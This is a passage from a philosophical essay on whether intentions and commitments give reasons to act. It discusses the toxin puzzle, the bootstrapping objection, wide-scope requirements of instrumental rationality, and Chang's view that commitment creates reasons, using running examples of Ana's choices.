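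If Ana drinks the toxin, she will be ill and wish she had poured it away. If she pours it away, she will have no regrets. Neither part of the condition holds, so she should abandon any intention to drink it. She can foresee this at midnight, so under the linking principle she can't form the intention, and she doesn't get the million.

It isn't obvious why the diner's preferences after dinner should count for more than her preferences at the table, since the later ones are not better informed. According to Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Bratman later grounded the condition in a broader account of agential authority, which concerns what makes an action fully the agent's own.

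The main objection is that people's future regrets may have little to do with the reasons for their plans. Hinchman illustrates this by changing the toxin case. Suppose Ana has to give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon and has just thought of a serious objection to her argument. Reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would distract her from preparing, which would be worse for her than the illness, since that won't begin until the evening. If she drinks the toxin without reconsidering, she will be glad that she kept her mind on the lecture. If she reconsiders and pours it away, she will regret having reconsidered. Suppose also that carrying out her intentions matters so much to her that she would regret simply forgetting to drink it. She then meets both parts of the condition.

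Hinchman argues that she still can't form the intention. If she did think about the toxin tomorrow, she would push it away with relief, just as before. The lecture gives her a reason not to think about the toxin, but no reason to drink it. He compares this to a second billionaire who offers another million for keeping the intention until the afternoon. The second prize can't get her to keep an intention that the first couldn't get her to form. He thinks the test is whether she could later regret having trusted the self who made the plan, and a good lecture doesn't show that this self was right about the toxin.

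This is a good objection if Ana really can't form the intention in the new case, but Hinchman himself once thought she could. Someone who is sure she won't reconsider might decide to drink the toxin much as people decide to do other unpleasant things they would rather not think about.

Holton describes an agent who should keep to his decision even though he fails the condition. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and commits himself to whichever of them he is with. All three can see that he should choose one and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking his commitment, and if he is discontented by nature, he will have regrets even if he keeps it. He fails the condition either way. He should settle on one of them because nobody can trust him while he keeps changing his mind, however he would feel afterwards.

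## Whether an intention is itself a reason to act

Suppose Saturday comes and Ana stays at home without having changed her mind about the visit. Something seems to have gone wrong, even if staying at home was no worse than going. Verbeek's *On the Normativity of Intentions* starts from a similar lapse, in which he decided to phone a colleague and then didn't. The simplest explanation is that deciding to phone gave him a reason to do it, which he then ignored. If that is right, Ana's decision is itself a reason to visit, on top of any effort it saves or regret it spares her.

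Most philosophers reject this explanation because of a short argument called the bootstrapping objection. Smith (2015) argues in *One dogma of philosophy of action* that they have accepted the objection too readily.

### The bootstrapping objection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If intending to do something is a reason to do it, then deciding on an option adds weight to the case for it.
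2. The added weight could turn something a person ought not to do into something she ought to do.
3. Deciding can't do that.
4. So intending to do something is not a reason to do it.

Suppose Ana's reasons for the visit weigh 4 and her reasons against it weigh 5. She ought not to go, but she decides to go anyway. If her intention counts as a reason with a weight of 2, her reasons for going now outweigh her reasons against by 6 to 5, although nothing has changed about her friend, the band or the fare.

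Treating an intention as a reason looks worse when the aim is wrong. Suppose a man leaving a café in the rain considers taking a stranger's umbrella. Staying dry weighs 4 and the stranger's claim to the umbrella weighs 5, so he ought to leave it. But if he decides to take it, and his decision adds a reason of weight 2, the case for taking it rises to 6 and he ought to take it. Verbeek's example is someone who intends to poison a rich uncle for the inheritance. The case against murder is so strong that an extra 2 wouldn't outweigh it, but it seems wrong that the decision should count in favour of the murder at all.

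Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, named the objection in honour of Bratman. In his version, someone has no reason for or against an act. If intentions are reasons, deciding to do it gives her one reason for it and leaves none against, so she ought to do it. Broome finds this implausible, and asks how anyone could create a reason "out of nothing". Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, quotes a second example, in which the reasons are slightly against going to Paris, but someone miscalculates and decides to go. She soon discovers the mistake, before she has changed her circumstances by investing in the trip, for example by buying a ticket she can't return. Broome says she should change her mind, but if her intention were a reason, it might be enough to keep her to the wrong decision.

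Bratman's use of the objection was more limited. According to Piller, in 1981 he regarded bootstrapping as a problem to contain, and even accepted that an irrational intention can make it rational to take the means to an end one should not intend. His best-known version, from 1987, concerns a person who acts against her best judgement. Suppose Ana judges the concert better but, out of weakness, settles on the visit. If her intention gave her a further reason to walk to the station, she might then have more reason to walk there than to the hall. But she thinks the intention was a mistake, so it would be odd for her to count it as a reason to walk to the station.

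At the same time, Bratman thought that intentions bear directly on what to do next. Mintoff discusses Bratman's example of a driver with two equally good routes to San Francisco, the 101 and the 280. Once the driver has chosen the 101, that intention and his belief that he must turn right to reach it seem enough to justify turning right. He doesn't also need to cite a desire to stick to his plans. Bratman could hold both views because he treated the intention as a framework reason, which adds no weight to either route.

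### Weak reasons and reasons for the means

It is no safer to say that Ana's intention gives her a reason only to take the means to the visit, and no further reason for the visit itself, because Bratman's example is already about means. If the extra weight leads Ana to walk to the station when she would otherwise have walked to the hall, she ends up at her friend's house just as she would if the weight had been added to the visit itself.

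Making the reason weaker doesn't avoid the problem either. As Smith points out, philosophers usually direct the objection at any reason an intention might provide, however slight. If Ana's intention weighs only 0.5, the visit still loses, by 4.5 to 5. But if the considerations in favour had weighed 4.8, it would have won by 5.3 to 5. In general, if the considerations for an act weigh $F$, those against weigh $A$, and the intention weighs $w$, deciding reverses the verdict whenever

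$$0 < A - F < w.$$

However small $w$ is, it will reverse some verdict if decisions can be close enough. Even the slightest reason is decisive when no reason opposes it, as in Broome's first example. Brunero (2007), in another paper called *Are intentions reasons?*, also rejects the proposal that intentions count only in exact ties.

### Intentions that carry no weight

The first premise treats all intentions alike, but Piller denies that irrational intentions provide any reason, because an irrational attitude cannot make another attitude rational. For example, a man who irrationally believes that he is the King of France gains no support from that belief for his belief that France is a monarchy.

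Smith makes a similar point by comparing a decision against one's own judgement to the horrible noises of a tuba that has fallen down the stairs. We can learn little about tubas in general from those noises. The decision likewise comes from agency that isn't working properly, and Smith thinks this defect best explains why the decision provides no reason to act.

Irrational states sometimes provide reasons. For example, someone who is thirsty because they pointlessly went without water all day still has a reason to drink. Piller replies that thirst is special because people normally get rid of it by drinking, whereas the way to get rid of an irrational intention is to drop it rather than carry it out.

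Treating an intention as a reason may also count the same consideration twice. If Ana decided on the visit because her friend has had a bad month, then counting her decision as a further reason seems to count the bad month again. Piller answers that counting both an option's goodness and the features that make it good carries the same danger, and that we can avoid it in both cases.

His main reply works for Bratman's example, but whether it works more generally depends on which intentions are defective. If every intention that goes against the balance of reasons is defective, then Ana's decision carries no weight when the reasons stand at 4 against 5, and deciding never makes a wrong choice right. But then an intention can only support an option that was already at least as good as the others. If some intentions against the balance are not defective, deciding can still make a wrong choice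 right, and Broome will object to that.

### Reopening the question

Smith's reply to the Paris example challenges the second premise. He allows that a bad decision might create a reason to go, but argues that the bad reasoning behind it is a stronger reason to reopen the question. To reopen it, the traveller has to give up her intention, which removes any reason the intention provided. If Ana finds that she miscalculated, she reconsiders with the score back at 4 to 5, rather than acting on the score of 6 to 5, and stays at home.

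Smith believes this applies even when the decision happens to be right. He imagines drunkenly deciding to go to France because he expects to become best friends with the singer Serge Gainsbourg. As it happens, flights are cheap, he needs a holiday and his real friends are all there. Smith thinks he should still abandon the intention and reconsider when sober.

Small errors may not require this. Suppose 51 per cent of the weight of reasons is against going to France, but an agent, by a slip, thinks that 50.1 per cent is in favour and decides to go. Smith says that each side has only its intuitions about whether the decision shifts the balance, and that the objector's should not automatically win.

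Mintoff describes a case that is harder for Smith because nobody has made a mistake. After the driver has settled on the 101, he learns that a new section of the 280 has opened, making that route slightly more convenient. He would lose nothing by changing his mind, and he would have chosen the 280 if he had known. Suppose each route was worth 10 and the new section adds 1 to the 280. If his intention adds 2 to the 101, he should stay with the 101, by 12 to 11, but Mintoff thinks the driver should obviously switch.

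He uses this against Howard Sobel's suggestion that intentions give reasons to people who value being steadfast, but it counts equally against a reason that comes directly from the intention. Smith could say that the new information is also a reason to reopen the question. But if errors and new information both cancel the reason, it is hard to see when it would lead the driver to stick with the 101, except in a tie or after a very small error.

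### Promises and love

The third premise, that deciding can't change what one ought to do, is appealing partly because of the idea that nothing comes from nothing. Piller tests this idea using Holton's statement of the objection, which is that we surely can't give ourselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it. If we replace "intending" with "promising", the statement is plainly false.

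Piller explains that people create promises but don't create the general fact that promises are reasons. Broome similarly holds that morality always requires Ana to do something if she has promised to do it, so when she makes a promise, a requirement that was there all along applies to her. Piller thinks a standing principle about intentions is no more mysterious than the one about promises.

This shows that a reason of this kind wouldn't be mysterious, but not that one exists. Unlike an intention, a promise also gives someone else a claim. If Ana had promised to visit, her friend could hold her to it or release her. But she can drop a mere intention herself, so any reason it gave her would last only as long as she liked.

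Broome has used the objection against beliefs as well. Everyone accepts that if $p$ then $p$, so if beliefs were reasons, believing $p$ would be a reason to believe $p$. Piller replies that evidence has to raise the probability of what it supports. Under a standard rule for updating probabilities,

$$P_{\text{new}}(p) = 1 \times P_{\text{new}}(p) + 0 \times P_{\text{new}}(\text{not-}p),$$

so becoming more confident of $p$ gives no further boost to $p$. This is a good answer about belief, but it doesn't carry over to Ana, whose intention would be supporting the visit, not itself.

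Smith compares intention with love. If Ana loves her friend, her love is a reason to treat that friend differently from other people, even if someone else would be a better candidate for it. If Ana stopped loving her friend, she would lose that reason. Someone who values counting blades of grass also has some reason to count them, and other people have some reason to let him. Smith argues that since these attitudes seem to create reasons, anyone who denies that intentions do too has to show how intentions differ. He concludes only that we should suspend judgement about whether intentions formed by reasonably sound deliberation create reasons.

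Intending differs from loving in some obvious ways. Ana can't decide to love someone by Saturday, but she can decide to see an accountant on Monday without caring about the accountant or the accounts. On Smith's account, love gives reasons because loving someone is valuable, and responding properly to this value involves treating the person specially. For his comparison to work, intending would have to be valuable in a similar way. He suggests that deliberation expresses people's capacity to shape their own lives, which is plausible for a choice of career but less so for an appointment with an accountant.

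### Thirty dollars to mow a lawn

Mintoff has a more direct argument that intentions can make actions rational. Suppose someone offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the ten weeks he will be away. Before you agree, mowing it would be irrational because it takes effort. But you could sincerely agree, which involves intending to mow it, and nobody would then call you irrational for mowing it. In Sobel's example, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, whether or not you later do. Mintoff thinks a rational agent could accept either offer. Since rational agents don't intend to do irrational things, he concludes that forming the intention must make the action rational.

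He considers several explanations. One is that a decision might remove the alternatives, as when a woman who doesn't want to answer the door handcuffs herself to the stove. But she has then lost control of what she does, and that doesn't make her action rational. Another is that a decision might lead to further steps that make the action more attractive, as booking a hotel makes a holiday in France more attractive. But driving over and unloading the mower doesn't make mowing more attractive. He concludes that we should look seriously at the idea that intentions provide reasons of their own, but leaves defending it for another occasion.

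The pencil example is a small-scale version of the toxin puzzle, and anyone who thinks Ana can't intend to drink the toxin can say the same about handing over the pencil. The only difference is that handing it over is so little trouble that many people would do it anyway.

The lawn is a better example, but the reason to mow it probably comes from the agreement. A man who takes the thirty dollars with no intention of mowing has as much reason to mow as someone who agreed sincerely, because he also gave his word and accepted the money.

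Piller and Verbeek describe a case that involves no agreement. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Alice and Bill. She decides that Alice will get the treat if a coin lands heads, and it does. She now has a reason to give it to Alice, which she wouldn't have if she had assigned heads to Bill. Her decision changes what she ought to do, but only because fairness requires her to respect the method she chose, much as it required Cullity's group to respect a vote.

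### Bratman's later concession

In 2009, Bratman argued that an intention can sometimes give a person a reason to take the means to what they intend. As Smith reports the argument, governing oneself partly consists in having intentions that are means-end coherent. If Ana is settled on the visit but never decides how to get there, she is failing to govern herself. Bratman assumes that people have reason to govern themselves, and infers that they have a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on what coherence gets them.

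This concession covers only the means to an end that the agent already intends, and it depends on there being a reason for self-governance. Bratman denies that intentions provide such reasons in general. In the same paper he repeats the example of someone who decides against her own judgement, and she is presumably not governing herself when she carries out the decision.

The argument is incomplete, because Ana could also make her attitudes coherent by giving up the visit. On Broome's own account, rationality requires only that she either intend to catch the train or give up the visit. A reason to be coherent therefore favours catching the train only if she keeps her intention to visit.

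### The poisoner

Wrongful aims are the hardest test for the view that intentions are reasons. Smith points out that there are many reasons to act wrongly. Someone who is obliged to rush a gunman still has a strong reason to run away, which is why we admire him if he doesn't. This somewhat weakens the umbrella example, since staying dry was already a reason to steal the umbrella. But running away would save the man's life and the umbrella would keep off the rain, whereas it is much less clear what reason the poisoner's decision adds to the one the money already gives him.

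Smith accepts that an intention to commit genocide provides no reason to do so, but he denies that we can infer anything from this about a well-considered intention to help the poor. He is right as a matter of logic, so the case of the poisoner doesn't prove that no intention provides a reason. But this doesn't explain why one intention would provide a reason and the other wouldn't. The obvious explanation is that helping the poor is good and genocide is evil, which would be true even if nobody intended either.

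Piller's exclusion of irrational intentions doesn't clearly cover the poisoner's intention, because he may have reasoned flawlessly from what he wants. Piller leaves open whether to judge an intention by the agent's other attitudes or by facts about the world. A consistent villain's intention may be rational given his other attitudes. The facts about the poisoner's uncle would exclude his intention, but facts could also exclude Ana's when the considerations are 5 to 4 against the visit.

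Mintoff doesn't discuss wrongful agreements. Suppose someone pays a man thirty dollars in advance to slash a neighbour's tyres. If the man would rather have the money and do the job than do neither, he meets Gauthier's condition for keeping a commitment. Mintoff could say that slashing the tyres would be rational but wrong, which is close to the conclusion the objection was meant to make us reject.

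Bratman's concession faces the same difficulty. Smith says that Bratman ends with a worry about Iago, the villain of *Othello*, who governs himself very well. If self-governance gives Ana a reason to catch her train, it seems to give Iago a reason to take the steps needed to ruin Othello. Other reasons would heavily outweigh this one, so Iago still ought not to take those steps, but that will not satisfy anyone who thinks his plan gives him no reason at all.

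Verbeek deals with wrongful aims best. He thinks intentions can have authority, as a doctor's prescription does. You have a reason to take what your doctor prescribes even if another drug would be slightly better, but not if she prescribes daily heroin. Likewise, an intention can provide a reason only within limits set by other reasons, and the poisoner's intention is outside them. Verbeek also thinks an intention has this kind of authority only if the agent was better placed to judge when deciding than when acting. The traveller to Paris has since discovered her mistake, so her decision has no authority either.

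Within the limits, Verbeek accepts that a decision can justify a slightly worse option. Phone companies used to ring him at dinnertime, when he was busy feeding his children and couldn't judge their offers properly, so he decided never to do that sort of business over the phone. He thinks this decision justifies refusing even a good deal. It may well, but we can explain that by treating the decision as evidence that he shouldn't trust his judgement at dinnertime. If a deal would save him £100 a year, he still loses that saving by refusing it.

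## Why incoherent plans are irrational if intentions are not reasons

A woman has decided to buy a certain car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer. But when a friend asks when she will make one, she says she never intends to. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, uses a conversation like this to show that something has gone wrong with her, whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz, like most philosophers, denies that people can create reasons just by deciding, so he has to explain what has gone wrong without saying that she is ignoring a reason her decision gave her to make an offer.

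In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) agrees with Raz about this, but he also thinks that a person is necessarily irrational if she doesn't intend what she believes is a necessary means to an end she intends. He therefore has to explain how both claims can be true.

### A requirement on the combination

Broome's solution is that rationality governs the combination of her attitudes, not any one of them. Slightly simplified, he holds that rationality requires of a person that, if at a given time

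1. she intends an end E,
2. she believes that E will happen only if M does, and
3. she believes that M will happen only if she intends it at that time,

then she intends M at that time.

The third condition excludes some harmless cases. In Broome's example, the Queen intends to catch a morning plane, for which she must be awake at six. She needn't intend to be awake then, because she is getting up at five to feed the corgis and expects to be awake anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) adds the case of a new student who intends to earn a doctorate and knows that she will eventually have to submit final paperwork. She needn't yet intend to submit it if she trusts herself to do so when the time comes.

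The requirement has what philosophers call wide scope, because it covers the whole conditional. A narrow-scope requirement would apply only to the means. If $I_E$ and $I_M$ stand for intending the end and the means, and $B$ for the two beliefs, the difference is

$$\text{wide: } \text{Required}\,[(I_E \text{ and } B) \rightarrow I_M] \qquad \text{narrow: } (I_E \text{ and } B) \rightarrow \text{Required}\,[I_M].$$

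Suppose Ana's neighbour Tom intends to count every brick in the town hall, for no reason except that he has decided to. He can't see the upper storeys from the street, and he correctly believes he will have to hire scaffolding for £600. Today is the last day to book it, so he believes he must decide now. He still intends to count the bricks, but he refuses to hire the scaffolding.

| What Tom could do | Are his attitudes coherent? | Is it a good idea? |
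|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan and still refuse to hire the scaffolding | No | No |
| Keep the plan and decide to hire the scaffolding | Yes | No, because he would waste £600 |
| Give up the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Convince himself, with no evidence, that binoculars would do | Yes | No, because he would be wrong |

Under the narrow-scope requirement, Tom must decide to hire the scaffolding as long as he has the intention and the beliefs. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, Tom has a reason to waste £600. The result is worse when the end is wicked. Someone who intends to stay in power, and believes that he must kill a rival to do it, would have a reason to intend the killing.

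On the wide-scope version, Tom can satisfy the requirement in any of the last three ways. The requirement doesn't determine which he should choose, so he has to consider the cost of the scaffolding and the pointlessness of the count to see that he should give up the plan.

### Raz's objection and Broome's reply

Raz argues that the wide-scope version doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose Tom has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination. He can do so by hiring the scaffolding or by giving up the count. Raz thinks people have a reason to do whatever would make them comply with their reasons, so Tom has a reason to do each, though no reason to do both. He would not have had the reason to hire if he had never formed the plan, so Raz thinks it would be hair-splitting to deny that his intention gave him that reason.

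Broome replies that this inference is invalid. "You have a reason (to do Y if X)" and "X" don't together imply that you have a reason to do Y. The same pattern fails for necessity. It is necessary that if Ana is on the nine o'clock train, she is on a train. But when she is on the nine o'clock train, it still isn't necessary that she is on a train, since she could have stayed at home.

Broome also gives an example to show that a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and you could do this by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. He says you have a reason to eat lunch and no reason at all to kill yourself.

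Raz is not persuaded. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), a reply to his critics, he points out that strong reasons against an act don't show that there is no reason for it. When someone says there is a reason to do something, we assume they mean a fairly weighty one, so mentioning a tiny reason sounds absurd even if it exists. He asks whether Broome's verdict would be so clear if your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower that will die within two days anyway.

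Raz may be right that a very weak reason to avoid incoherence would be hard to detect. But even on his view, that reason would support hiring the scaffolding and giving up the count equally. Suppose hiring it is worth −6 to Tom, giving up is worth 0, and avoiding incoherence adds 1 to each. Hiring then comes to −5 and giving up to 1, so giving up is still better by 6. In the bootstrapping cases, by contrast, the extra weight goes only to what the agent has decided to do. However, a reason to avoid incoherence would also give a poisoner who refuses to buy poison some reason to buy it, which both Raz and Broome find unacceptable.

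Raz takes his argument to show that people don't always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Broome says he used to assume that they do, but that he was "simply being careless". He compares rationality with other sources of requirements, such as grammar and convention. Convention requires you to offer your right hand when you shake hands, but that doesn't settle whether you have any reason to do so. In Broome (2005), *Does rationality give us reasons?*, he concludes that we have no grounds for saying that rational requirements give us reasons, though he doesn't claim that they give us none. According to Daoust (2020), who discusses the requirement to have consistent beliefs, by 2013 Broome was convinced that such requirements do give us reasons, but still couldn't find a satisfactory argument for this.

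### Irrationality as a malfunction

In his own explanation, Raz separates two things that philosophers usually discuss together. The first is the reason to take a means, which comes from the value of the end, whether or not anyone intends that end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has no interest in feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to buy food, because she has a reason to feed the child.

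The other is the fault in someone like the car buyer, which Raz locates in how her mind is working. She isn't responding to what she takes to be her reasons as an effective agent would. This is a malfunction even when the result is fortunate, as when a would-be murderer never gets round to buying poison.

Raz also denies that this is a special, "instrumental" kind of irrationality. Suppose one teacher believes he ought to care about teaching well but can't bring himself to. Another does care, and believes that this requires writing detailed comments on essays, but is too self-indulgent to write them. Only the second fails to take the means to an end he has, yet both suffer from weakness of will. Chronic indecision can likewise stop someone from adopting an end or from pursuing one. Raz concludes that the same standards apply to reasoning about ends and about means, and that there is no separate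 instrumental rationality.

The philosopher Mark Schroeder objected that if it is valuable to be rational, people must have a reason to avoid each malfunction, and so a reason to take the means to their ends. Raz answers that a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Hearing is worth having even though there may be no value in hearing a particular car alarm. Raz also describes a man who intends to buy milk for his baby. The man's reason to go to the shop is that the baby needs milk, and it would be odd for him to go in order to avoid being irrational.

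In the same reply, Raz says that failing to intend a necessary means isn't always irrational. His example is a smoker who intends to give up and believes the only way is to stop completely, but who is still working up the nerve. Broome's exact formula can allow for this case, because the smoker doesn't believe he has to form the intention now. The formula applies once the decision can't wait any longer, and such urgent cases may be rare.

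Raz's account has more difficulty explaining why incoherence seems to call for a response. Ana learns something about how well her eyes work when an optician tells her that her eyesight is poor, but if a friend points out that she intends to make the visit and has ruled out every way of getting there, she will feel that she has to change something.

### Kolodny's challenge

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Niko Kolodny's wider doubts about coherence. Kolodny asks what reason anyone has to be coherent as such, apart from the reasons for particular beliefs and intentions. If there is none, people who try to be coherent may be pursuing only what he calls "psychic tidiness".

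The fact that coherent people tend to do better doesn't explain why incoherent plans are irrational, because a reason to have a tendency is not a reason to act on it every time, as in Raz's example of hearing. Coherence also doesn't reliably lead people to do what they have reason to do, since Tom could become coherent by wasting £600. And a reason to be coherent would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but evidence normally supports beliefs, while something good about the action usually supports an intention.

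Jonathan Way has suggested that intending an end without intending the means is wasteful. Tom will keep watching for opportunities and checking his progress on a project he can't complete. This waste is a real drawback, but other considerations could outweigh it. If Tom enjoys thinking about the bricks, the plan may be worth the attention it takes up, even though his attitudes are still incoherent.

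Kolodny denies that there is any general reason to be coherent. One way to develop his view is to say that an incoherent person always has some other fault. Tom's is easy to find, because he shouldn't intend to count the bricks. Ana's case is harder, because she may either visit her friend or stay at home. If she intends the visit and refuses to take the train, neither attitude need be wrong on its own. A defender can reply that without the intention to take the train, she has good evidence that she won't get there. Her intention to visit is then pointless and uses up some of her attention, so she would do better to drop it. But this reply assumes that she knows, or at least should know, that she doesn't intend to take the train.

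Kolodny also has to explain why incoherence seems so clearly wrong. According to his transparency account, when we tell Ana that she is being irrational, we draw her attention to something she already thinks she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to means and ends in two steps. Ana can tell that her attitudes don't fit together, so she should work out which to change. Once she has reached a view about that, she feels pressure to act on it because she believes she has a reason to. That belief could be false. If Tom thinks the count is well worth £600, he will feel that he ought to hire the scaffolding, even though he has no reason to.

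One objection to Kolodny's account concerns a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. She believes that she can carry out the killing only by poisoning the office coffee, and she decides to do that. Her decision goes against her reasons and her own view of them, so on Kolodny's account nothing has improved. But it makes her plan more coherent. If this means that she now satisfies some requirement, the pressure to be coherent can't come entirely from what people believe about their reasons.

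### Whether the conflict is between beliefs

Another explanation begins with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that people who intend to do something generally think they will do it. In his review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram illustrates this with a man who says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. We take him to be joking. Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, and that incoherent plans are irrational because they involve irrational beliefs.

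If they are right, Ana believes the first two of these claims, and the third follows from them:

1. I will visit my friend.
2. I will visit her only if I intend to catch the train.
3. I intend to catch the train.

She should therefore accept the third claim or give up one of the others. If she gives up the first, she no longer intends the visit, and if she gives up the second, she no longer thinks that she has to intend to catch the train. Either way, her plan is coherent. But she might accept the third claim without intending to catch the train, and then her beliefs would be consistent but her plan would not. Kieran Setiya responds that a mistake like this about one's own intentions is itself irrational. He needs a special argument for that, because having a false belief is not usually incoherent.

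The theory is attractive because it doesn't have to posit a reason to act coherently, and most people accept that beliefs should be consistent. Raz questions whether they should be, arguing that finding a contradiction shows only that at least one of your beliefs is false and gives you no reason to abandon any particular one.

A more serious difficulty is that people can intend to do things without believing they will succeed. In an example of Bratman's, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he doesn't believe he will, because he knows he tends to ride his bicycle home on autopilot. Suppose he also knows he would have to turn off at the bridge to get there, and refuses to intend to do so. His plan is just as incoherent as Ana's, but he lacks the first belief in the argument, so the cognitivist can't explain what is wrong with it.

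R. Jay Wallace relies on the weaker claim that someone who intends to do something believes that it is possible. The cyclist does think it possible that he will stop at the shop. If he also knows that he doesn't intend to turn off, and that he can't stop there unless he intends to turn off, then his beliefs conflict after all. But Wallace's version doesn't explain what is wrong with intending both to go to a match and not to go, since it is consistent to believe that each is possible.

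Raz adds that Wallace may have found a symptom of the irrationality rather than its source. A false belief that something is possible normally harms people by leading them to waste effort on it. The incoherent person won't make that effort, so the belief harms her less than it would anyone else.

### Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman rejects cognitivism, and he no longer thinks the practical benefits of planning fully explain why incoherent plans are irrational. The benefits explain why people with limited time should be planners. But suppose that on Friday night Ana intends to make the visit and rejects every way of getting there, and her friend cancels before the incoherence does her any harm. The fact that coherent planning is usually beneficial doesn't show what was wrong with her on Friday. Smart's complaint about rule worship applies here as well as to stability over time.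 *Rational Planning Agency* therefore adds that demands such as coherence and consistency reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself.

There is no clear answer to where the car buyer stands on buying the car, because she has settled on buying it and also ruled out the only way to do so. So she can't be governing herself in this matter, whatever happens later. Coherence is therefore part of governing herself on each occasion, not just a habit that tends to help. Together with the reason for self-governance that Bratman appealed to in 2009, this would give her a reason to be coherent every time.

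Bratman still has to show that people have this reason. Millgram says that Bratman treats self-governance as an end that human planners have and that makes sense of the rest of their planning. Millgram objects that this argument won't convince Raz's side, who deny that having an end gives anyone a reason to pursue it. Bratman would therefore have to show that self-governance is valuable, and he asserts this without argument.

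Millgram also doubts that people care about self-governance as much as the argument requires. Many enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, and they have children or take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. Bratman says at one point that he is discussing only people who care about governing themselves, but this restriction raises another objection. A battalion commander carries out other people's orders, and his superiors expect his plans to be coherent. If he intends to take a bridge and rejects every way of reaching it, the same thing has gone wrong as when someone running her own life plans incoherently, so the explanation should be the same.

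Bratman could reply that the commander has to make the order his own plan before he can carry it out. On the reading of the argument that Millgram prefers, unless a planner is coherent about the bridge, there is no fact about where he stands on it, and so no conclusion to assess as rational or irrational. Coherence is then not a means to self-governance, and the argument applies to the commander whatever he wants. But this argument seems closer to Raz's view than to Bratman's, because it describes a way of failing to function as a planner without by itself giving a reason to function better. Bratman is wary of such arguments because he thinks there can be agents who don't plan.

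### Treating an end as worth pursuing

Raz holds that having an end normally involves believing that it is worth having. If so, Tom believes that the brick count is worth pursuing. His belief makes it intelligible that he would look for scaffolding, but it doesn't make the count worth pursuing. Raz does allow that goals can affect reasons. For someone who has set out to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th is crucial, while for anyone else it is just a chance to find out what a marathon is like. The goal strengthens a reason to run, but Raz thinks a goal can do this only if it was worth adopting, so Tom's goal adds nothing to his reasons.

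Broome's requirement doesn't refer to the worth of an end. It also applies to someone who intends to watch another episode while judging that she should be working, so a person can be fully coherent in pursuing an end she doesn't believe is best. For a cognitivist, her expectation of achieving the end is what matters, and she can have that expectation without thinking the end is any good.

On Kolodny's account, an agent's sense that she must take the means to an intended end reflects what she already believes about her reasons. Ana may feel that she must catch the train, but that feeling is not evidence that the visit is better than the concert.

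Bratman is the only one of the four who argues that Ana has a genuine reason to be coherent, but she could satisfy it by dropping the visit, so it doesn't favour the visit over the concert. Alex Worsnip proposes that considerations of coherence are reasons to treat some combinations as off-limits in deliberation, much as the filter does in the 1988 design. Ana would then have a reason not to consider both keeping the visit and refusing every way of getting there. That reason is about how to deliberate, so the concert is still worth 8 to her and the visit 7.

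## Whether a commitment can make an option more valuable

The concert was worth more than the visit, so Ana's decision would have had to reverse that ranking to make the visit the better choice. The idea that a commitment adds value is more plausible when neither option was already better. It is also more plausible for projects that take years, since finishing a book you have worked on for a decade seems to matter more than finishing someone else's.

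### Two careers

Suppose Ana has places on two training courses, one in translation and one in physiotherapy. She has thought hard about both careers and doesn't think either is better. Then the translation course offers her a bursary of £500. If the careers had been exactly equal, the bursary would settle the matter, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. With $T$ for translation, $T^+$ for translation with the bursary, and $P$ for physiotherapy,

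$$T^+ \succ T \ \text{ and } \ T \sim P \ \text{ together imply } \ T^+ \succ P.$$

But £500 is very little compared with a working life, so Ana can reasonably still think that neither career is better, in which case the two were not equal to begin with.

She might not know which career is better. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation in the philosopher Ruth Chang's example about the taste of tea and coffee. Someone with both cups in front of her knows how each tastes, and a little sugar may improve the tea without making it better than the coffee. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable, though they disagree about what the word means, as Chang notes in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the subject. Chang thinks that we can still compare many of these options, and that they are on a par.

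Choosing between such options can be expensive. Suppose Ana accepts the place in translation, and transferring between courses costs £2,000. If £500 is too little to decide between the careers, £2,000 may also be too little, so she can reasonably pay to transfer to physiotherapy. A week later, she can just as reasonably pay another £2,000 to transfer back. She is now on the course she started with and has £4,000 less. Neither transfer looked like a mistake when she made it, but she would clearly have been better off staying in translation throughout.

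### Chang on creating reasons

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that people can create reasons by committing themselves. In her main example, you have been seeing Harry for a while when he tells you he needs a kidney. Your reasons for and against giving him one of yours don't settle what to do. Committing yourself to Harry involves willing his need to be a reason for you to help him, and Chang thinks that this makes it one. You may then have most reason to give him the kidney.

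She compares this with giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a short word for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can stipulate that "glig" means that, and from then on it does, at least for her. Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't require anyone else to know about it.

Chang also distinguishes a commitment from an intention. She accepts that merely intending to give Harry a kidney creates no reason to do it. A policy of treating his need as a reason doesn't create one either, because if the need isn't already a reason, the policy is a kind of pretence. On her view, Ana could decide on translation just to get the form in on time, without creating any reason to be a translator. To create one, she would have to commit herself, perhaps by willing the pleasure of finding the right word to be a reason to spend her life looking for it.

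Promises create reasons through a standing principle, but Chang doesn't think commitments can work this way. Someone who commits herself takes herself to be creating a reason, and if the reason came from a standing principle, she would be mistaken. A principle that gave people reasons only when they made this mistake would be strange. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, she also rejects explanations that appeal to social practices, human interests or values.

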